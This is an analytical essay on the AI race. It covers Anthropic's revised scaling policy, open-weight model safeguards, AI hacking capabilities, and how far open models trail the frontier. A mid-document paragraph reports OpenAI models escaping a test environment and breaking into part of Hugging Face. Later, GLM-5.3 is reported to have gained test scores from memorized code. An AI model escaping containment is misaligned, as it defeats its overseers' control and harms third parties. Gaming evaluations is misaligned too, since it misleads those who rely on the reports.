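Written promises are another kind of evidence, and Anthropic's became weaker in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as including a commitment to pause. By Anthropic's own account, the commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced it with promises that depend on competitors:

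- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
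- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries supporters of racing most. The first one doesn't define how many months make a lead significant. It also concerns all competitors, so a two-year lead over China would not be enough if OpenAI were two months behind. The working definition of "highly capable" in version 3.0 was narrow. It covered models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, so a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking would not have counted.

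The policy does restrict one use of the argument that others would go ahead anyway. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its separate oversight trust must both approve.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new version. The first was that the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that no single company could provide some of the safeguards, such as protecting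 model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". The third reason is serious, because a company bound by an unconditional promise it could not meet would have to stop indefinitely, but a promise that lapses when rivals catch up gives no protection in a close race.

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might also pause in cases these promises don't cover. Version 3.4, from July, keeps the condition about a significant lead and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. The November pause suggests that Anthropic may be willing to do more than it has promised, at least while it has the top public model.

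### Who the less cautious developers are

Sacks was talking about countries, while Anthropic's policy is about companies. If Anthropic alone slowed down, another American company would set the frontier. A Chinese developer would take the lead only if all the American leaders slowed for long enough. Evidence about Chinese safeguards therefore matters mostly for a joint American slowdown and has little bearing on whether one company should slow down alone.

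Anthropic's *2028* collects some of this evidence. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

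These differences are large and all in the same direction, so Chinese models probably had weaker safeguards. However, the company that chose these examples competes with the developers it describes. The DeepSeek model is from May 2025, which is old for this field. The count of published evaluations measures openness about testing, and a developer may test without publishing.

Refusal rates also matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Whether a developer publishes its weights probably matters more than how well the model refuses, and nationality doesn't reliably predict that decision. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, their safeguards will matter more, and fewer of their models will be freely available.

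Chinese developers also differ among themselves. Z.ai helped write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Anthropic accepts that a growing number of researchers in China are concerned about safety, but thinks their concern has not yet led to practices as good as those in America.

Being authoritarian is different from being careless. A Chinese company could take great care to stop terrorists from misusing its model and still provide it to the police for surveillance. Anthropic's political worry would remain even with better safeguards, and it would not apply to a careless developer in a democracy.

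Not everyone agrees that the leaders are cautious. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) induces others to race. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, any developer that considers itself the most careful can justify going faster by arguing that slowing down would help less careful ones, and several can do so at once. OpenAI and Anthropic could each speed up to stop the other from taking the lead, and Chinese developers would then have more to copy from both.

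## Whether safety depends on the lead or on the level reached

Supporters and critics of racing mostly agree that capable free models are dangerous, but disagree about how to limit the danger. Many people who build or use these models think they do more good than harm. If they are right, raising the level of the models that everyone can use would be an argument for racing.

### The case for free models

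The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also consider it risky to rely only on closed models, which can be broken into or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. When a few companies provide all the capable models, each such failure affects many people. Many of the signatories also have a commercial reason to sign, because they sell chips, computing or software that cheap models make more valuable.

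An incident that summer gave the letter some support, though it is only one case. OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Hugging Face used the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated.

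AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) focuses more on power. It argues that if open models always trail the frontier, workers, small firms and public bodies will have to rent their most important tool from a handful of companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Many developers were already adapting open models to their own needs, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

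Small countries have another reason to want open models, because they can keep a model they have downloaded, while a foreign company or its government can cut off access to a closed one. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* mentions that the American government briefly used an export control directive to restrict access to the newest versions of Anthropic's Mythos.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim was already disputable, and for hacking it is much harder to defend after 2026.

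### Misuse that favours the attacker

Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends on the kind of attack. In software, both sides use the same skill to find holes, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. In biology, defenders gain less, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine needs trials, factories and willing patients.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, collects some of the evidence on biology. The best closed models had already outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent, against 60 percent for human experts. Making a pathogen takes much more than doing well on a test, but the monitoring companies use to prevent this misuse does not work for open models. The Arms Control Association's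 *Unleashing AI for Peace* reaches the same conclusion about chemical and nuclear weapons, and argues that governance modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough.

The February essay also quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He thinks a small laboratory might release an open model in 2028 that is as good as the best models of early 2027. He expects that governments and leading companies would by then have AI so much better that it could find most terrorists who used the open model and limit the damage from the rest, though he says he is not confident of this. The essay expresses doubt, because the plan seems to require watching people who run open models all over the world within about two years. No country could impose that alone, and few people in AI openly want it. Models that could help with a biological weapon are also arriving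 before the superior AI that is supposed to prevent their misuse.

### What a lead is worth

People who disagree about the value of a lead often disagree about what a defence requires.

If defenders need a fixed amount of time, the lag in months matters. A hospital that needs five months to replace its old software is safe with a six-month lag but exposed with a four-month one, however capable the models are. Kokotajlo's reply concerns a different kind of defence, in which a stronger AI beats a weaker one and the capability gap matters more than the lag in months.

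Some capabilities may have no adequate defence, and for those the level that open models reach matters. Suppose that once such a capability is freely available, there is a 2 percent chance each year of someone using it to cause a catastrophe. If open models lag the leader by six months, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years of the leader reaching that capability is 32.6 percent. Lengthening the lag to two years lowers the chance only to 30.5 percent.

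In this last case, racing cannot even postpone the harm. The skill becomes freely available once the leader has reached it and the lag has passed. If the leader reaches it a month sooner and followers do not speed up, the lag grows by a month and the skill becomes freely available on the same date. If followers speed up even slightly, that date comes earlier. A lead can postpone the harm only if it comes from holding followers back.

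### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the fullest account of how a lead gives time to prepare. Matching any given level of capability soon becomes cheap, as it did with GPT-3. So although policymakers can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, they will struggle to keep a particular capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long.

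Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and factories. Eventually, anyone with a large plot of land would have enough uranium in their soil, and inspectors would have to watch everybody. She thinks a permanent attempt to stop the spread of dangerous AI would similarly become more intrusive and less effective.

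Her alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, get new defensive tools into common software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more such work to complement limits on the models themselves.

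The buffer can be longer than the lag between frontier and open models, because it starts when a capability is forecast. If testers see a capability coming four months before frontier models reach it, and open models follow six months after that, defenders have ten months to prepare. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays to open releases.

She acknowledges that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Critical infrastructure may also be too hard to overhaul in time. Very fast progress could bring several new threats at once, and in that case she does not "particularly like our chances". She also does not offer the buffer as an answer to AI that escapes human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

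### When threats arrive faster than defences

Toner's worry about speed applies even if the lag never shrinks, because defensive work can pile up, as in the earlier example of danger thresholds. How soon defenders fall behind depends on how fast new capabilities arrive and how long the lag is. Suppose open models trail the leader by six months, and defenders can handle only one new capability at a time, taking four months for each. If the leader keeps adding capabilities less than four months apart, the backlog grows until open models gain a capability before defenders are ready for it.

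With one new capability a year, the defender finishes in month 4, two months before open models catch up, and then has eight months free. With four a year, the defender keeps up at first and then misses every deadline from the fourth capability on:

| Capability | Leader reaches it (month) | Open models reach it | Defence is ready | Months to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
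| 2nd | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4th | 9 | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| 5th | 12 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 8th | 21 | 27 | 32 | −5 |

The defender still has six months' notice of every capability, but loses a month on each because the work takes four months and a new capability arrives every three. Doubling the lag to 12 months only delays the first missed deadline from the fourth capability to the tenth. If the leader slowed to one capability every four months, the defender would always have two months to spare.

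Defenders could also speed up. If better tools cut the work to three months, or a second team shared it, the backlog would never form. Supporters of open models can fairly say that these models let more people help, but a defender who has only open models gets them on the same day as attackers and so has no time to prepare.

Real capabilities don't arrive in neat steps, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how fast AI's hacking abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. If the defender in the example needed four months of work for each doubling, it could still just keep up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was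 a single jump. Open models trailed by only four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests.

### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real test of the argument that a lead gives defenders time. In April, Anthropic selected a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and gave them $100 million in free use of the model under the name Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi thought it was necessary to restrict access to these partners and that every alternative was much worse.

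Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found in critical software, though finding a vulnerability does not fix it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one browser flaw that automated testing tools had missed for years, which a web page could trigger with a table of more than 65,535 rows. Many of the Firefox flaws were dangerous only in combination with others, so the number of bugs overstates the number of ways to break into the browser.

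Anthropic's lead may have been smaller than it appeared. The security company AISLE gave eight other models the code containing one of the most publicised bugs that Mythos Preview had found. All eight spotted the bug, including a small open model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text), according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had shown them where to look, and another open model wrongly called other vulnerable code safe. Building a working attack was also a separate skill from spotting a bug. As late as July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

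Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model. Z.ai then published the weights, less than five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so at least one open model arrived earlier than that.

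In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while two other leading open models scored zero (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

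Independent tests are useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate bug-finding test, however, code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). An open model has probably matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, but it is less clear that one has matched it at finding new flaws or completing long attacks.

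Little seemed to go wrong at first. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open in April. Then a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", strained emergency responders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

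Defenders had been fixing software for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too. A rise in disclosures is also weak evidence, because it can mean that defenders are finding more flaws. Lambert gives no evidence that open models caused the hacks.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. It had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, the browser that Mythos Preview had helped to secure in the spring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that it also built working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Defenders can evidently find flaws cheaply when they get a better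 model first, but so far each better model has given them more flaws to fix.

### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

Racing could also raise the total risk by leading companies to weaken their own safeguards. Some companies' safety policies allow this once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. The companies reason that anyone who wants to do harm can use the competitor's model instead. If a leader's advance helps a follower release such a model, the leader's policy may then allow it to weaken its own safeguards.

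GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that this reasoning can fail because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a company with 2 million users drops its safeguards against bad medical advice, and this causes one serious accident a year per million users, or two a year in total. If a company with 200 million users then does the same, there will be 200 more accidents a year, even though the bad advice was already available elsewhere.

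Judging a competitor's model is also hard. A company that looked only at GLM-5.3's correct answers in Irregular's bug-finding test, and not at how the model reached them, might overestimate the model's ability to find new flaws. The company could then remove its own safeguards while its model was still the more dangerous of the two. GovAI warns that one careless release could lead many companies to relax their standards at once, or that standards could slip in steps too small to notice.

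For some threats the companies' reasoning is sound. A skilled criminal group that already runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines gains little from a closed model of the same ability, but legitimate defenders lose something when safeguards block them. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that OpenAI's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has kept restrictions in place since GLM-5.3 and released GPT-6 Cyber with stricter identity checks and more monitoring. But GPT-6 Cyber was ahead of any open model, so the policies GovAI describes would not yet have allowed OpenAI to relax them.

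## How far open models trail and whether the lag is constant

Estimates published in 2026 put open or Chinese models two to ten months behind the frontier. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### The measurements

Three of the estimates, all by Epoch AI, use the ECI. The first found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three and a half months, or 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The second put the gap at four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026. The third, a separate comparison of countries, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

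Epoch AI gives a rough translation of ECI points into task length. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could finish about half the time, as the research organisation METR measures it. If that still holds, an 8-point gap means that the best closed model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open one can. The index's statistical method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, makes no assumption about how capabilities grow over time, so it doesn't build in a steady lag.

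Cloutier and colleagues use separate benchmarks for each of three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents). They think using one set for the whole period is a mistake, because each benchmark can only distinguish models for a while. For each era, they timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

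Government institutes have the most careful figures on how far open models trail in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a company network. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

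AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker liked, and Kimi K3 managed none. The assessment doesn't convert these results into months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations did so in an interview with Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking and China six to eight months behind in general.

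*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag, which is also one of the lowest. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The highest recent figure is a forecast of nine months, reported by Tom's Hardware in November. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and assumes that American measures against distillation will hold Chinese developers back further.

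| Source and date | What it compares | How it decides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | Open and closed | ECI, ignoring differences that could be noise | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | The same, day by day | 4 months, 8 points |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | China and United States | ECI, scores within 1 point count as equal | 7 months (4 to 14) |
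| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open models and the first closed model of an era | Separate benchmarks for each era | 8.5 months, then 4.8 or 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, hacking only | Closest closed model on the same tasks | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, hacking only | Direct comparison of scores | Well behind, no figure in months |
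| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | China and the West | Forecast | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and public closed models | Progress Index, another combined score | 93 days (64 at release) |

### Why 8 points is only four months

The 2026 figures for open models seem inconsistent. The frontier has recently gained 14 to 15 points a year on the ECI. At that rate, the 8-point gap should equal a lag of six to seven months, but the reported lag is four months.

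Most of the explanation is the rule Epoch AI uses to decide that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, it counts as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that is probably better. The 8-point gap includes no such allowance because it is the average difference between the two best scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

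The small difference that remains needs no special explanation. The frontier rises in jumps, so dividing the gap by an average speed gives only a rough estimate of the lag. The confidence interval for the gap is also 7 to 11 points, which at 14 to 15 points a year is a lag of roughly five and a half to nine and a half months.

The lag is sensitive to the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 149.94, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150.00. If an open model must have the higher score, GLM-5.1 had not caught GPT-5 and was eight months behind. If a difference of 0.06 points doesn't matter, it had caught up, and the lag is counted from the next clear rise in the frontier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The lag is then less than five months.

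The scores also change when new benchmark results come in. In the older data behind the comparison of countries, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 2 points below OpenAI's o3. In the 2026 data it is less than 1 point below. Scores within 1 point count as equal, so the change reduces DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated lag at release from about seven and a half months to about four.

Four months is therefore a generous estimate for open models. Six is the better number to set beside the 8 points.

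### Public tests and private tests

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark's questions, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the model's score rises more than its ability. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

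Across 17 benchmarks examined in 2026, open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high because testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and instead run its model through another hosting company, where a faulty setup can lower the score.

The time open models took to match OpenAI's o1 varies widely with the test used. On the index Raschka used, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. On the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months and an updated model to match o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had caught up after 11 months on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

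A change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in the autumn of 2026 looks like another example but is harder to interpret. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the index, the first built mostly on private datasets. A month after that, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and trailed the leader by 18 points instead of three.

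Tuning may not explain all of this. The new version also has different benchmarks, on which closed models may score lower too, and by late November the leader was a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In December the best open model was still only 93 days behind on the Progress Index, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, combines the same company's tests. That short lag is consistent with an 18-point gap if the frontier had just advanced sharply.

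A single average also hides large differences between tasks. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports Moonshot's own results, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 51.7 to 46.3 on one test of long programming jobs but loses by 31.5 to 65.0 on another programming test. Depending on which few benchmarks someone picked, the model could appear ahead of the frontier or far behind it.

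Open models look weaker in ordinary use than on many benchmarks, which are easier to train for. Agent Arena ranks models on the results of more than 17,500 real working sessions, such as whether users praised the work or had to correct it. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in that ranking but only 13th overall. Cloutier and colleagues found that the earlier Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable 5 rather than to the model itself.

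### Release dates and completion dates

Almost all these figures start from the day a model became available, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues say GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5, its counterpart for the general public.

The lag can be much longer when counted from the end of a closed model's training rather than from its release. According to Epoch AI, the first open model to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V2, which came out about 14 months after GPT-4's release and about 21 months after GPT-4 finished training. The second figure slightly overstates the lag, because DeepSeek must also have had its model for some time before releasing it.

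Which date to use depends on the question. Defenders can use a new model only once they have access to it, so their preparation time starts then, even if only a chosen group has access. Measuring how far open models trail the best AI in existence requires the date the best model was completed, which outsiders usually have to guess.

Changes in release policy can also look like changes in the lag. If leading developers hold finished models back for longer, followers get closer to the best public models without getting any closer to the best models that exist. While Anthropic's November pause on general releases lasts, measurements that count only publicly available closed models, such as Raschka's, will tend to understate the lag.

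Followers also hold back models and capabilities. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before releasing the weights, so the model's lag was 52 days when the service is counted and 64 days when only the weights are. Moonshot had also removed hacking data from the model's training. The released model solved 81 percent of the problems on one of the company's internal hacking tests, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot therefore chose part of the model's lag in hacking, and another developer might not make the same choice.

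### Open models and Chinese models

Chinese models were probably not far behind other open ones, even though the measured lag is seven months for China and three and a half months for open models over nearly the same years. Epoch AI points out that the gap between countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference between the two lags must come from the rules for deciding when a model has caught up. The comparison of countries allows a model to trail by only 1 point, while the comparison of open and closed models allows any difference that could be noise, which is often several points.

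Closed Chinese models do not appear to have been ahead of open ones, at least in the spring of 2026. In April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on the ECI, slightly below the 151.6 scored by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

The distinction would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the strongest Chinese models became closed, the lag of new open models might roughly double, while the lag of Chinese models would stay the same.

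### Whether the lag is shrinking, widening or going in cycles

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from hacking, where the estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. AISI used the same set of tasks throughout, which makes this more convincing than a comparison between two different indices. But the newer figure is based on two open models, and the two ranges overlap. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

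Later results are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the gap may be shrinking on one set of long hacking tasks. Every publicly tested model scored zero on them at the end of 2025, closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first that summer. In CAISI's record since early 2025, which The Decoder describes, the trends for Chinese and American models both rise, with the Chinese models behind throughout.

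The halving of catch-up times is weaker evidence. Cloutier and colleagues compare only three eras, and they chose the starting model of each with hindsight. They start the third with Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their benchmarks. Starting with GPT-5.2 would make the last catch-up time six months, only about 30 percent shorter than the previous era's 8.5 months. They also measure the time needed to catch the first model of an era, and leaders have usually released better models by then.

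The main evidence that the lag is widening comes from the 17 benchmarks. On both the public and the private ones, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Because the pattern appears in two separate sets of tests, it is probably not just noise, but a rise from a low point could also be part of a cycle. The ECI figures add little, because the lag rose by only half a month, from three and a half months to four, and the confidence interval is four months wide. The 11-month period without an open match for o1 was measured on one benchmark and ended in 2025. The nine-month lag is a forecast that depends on chips and distillation. It would be longer than the recent averages on public benchmarks, but shorter than the roughly 14 months open models took to match GPT-4.

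The figures from Raschka come closest to a constant lag:

| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |

These lags average 90 days and show no clear trend. The longest is R1's, which dates from the time when the lag on the 17 benchmarks was smallest. But each is measured at the release of a strong open model, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month. The next open model may not shorten the lag much. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model from that summer.

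Some of the ups and downs in the lag therefore come from developers releasing models one at a time, and would occur even if leaders and followers both improved at a steady rate. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a larger cycle, in which a leader finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. The summer of 2024 fits this pattern well. According to Epoch AI, the open Llama 3.1 405B was then statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September and the gap opened again.

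The lag is best described as cyclical. It is unclear whether its average is rising or falling, since the lag has grown on the 17 benchmarks and shrunk on AISI's hacking tasks. The average is about three to six months on public benchmarks and may be eight to ten on private ones. The evidence that open models trail by months rather than years is strong, because people with different tests and different interests keep finding this. The evidence on whether the average is changing is much weaker. There have been perhaps a dozen important open releases since mid-2024, and the choice of measurement rule can change the lag for any one of them by several months, so a trend of one month a year in either direction would be very hard to detect. A rise from three months to nine on the Progress Index would be easy to detect, and two or three more releases should be enough to tell whether it is happening.

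## What a constant lag implies when leaders speed up or slow down

Even if open models keep trailing the frontier by a few months, simple algebra shows that the lag alone doesn't imply that the leaders determine how fast everyone progresses.

### The simplest rule

Let *F*(*t*) be the frontier at time *t* and *O*(*t*) the level of the best open model, both in ECI points. If open models always trail by the same time *L*, then

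*O*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*)

The best open model today is as capable as the frontier was a time *L* ago. When the frontier gains 15 points a year and leads the best open model by 8 points, *L* is 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months, close to Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months.

The gap in points is the leader's speed times the lag, so a leader that doubles its speed to 30 points a year widens the gap from 8 points to 16. But 6.4 months later, open models are also gaining 30 points a year, twice their earlier rate. The lead has doubled in points but is still 6.4 months.

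If the leader instead slows to 7.5 points a year, the gap shrinks to 4 points, and two years after the slowdown the open level is 11 points lower than it would have been. If the leader stops completely, open models catch up after 6.4 months and then stop too.

So the constant-lag rule fully supports the ratchet objection, but only because it assumes that followers do whatever the leader did, a little later. The water-skier image in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* relies on the same assumption.

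### Why a steady lag doesn't prove copying

A leader at 160 points and a follower at 152 could each gain 15 points a year without ever seeing the other's work. The follower would always be 6.4 months behind, which fits the rule, although it copies nothing. If the leader halved its speed, this follower would pass it after 13 months, while a follower that obeyed the rule would never pass it. Nobody could tell the two followers apart from their scores before the slowdown.

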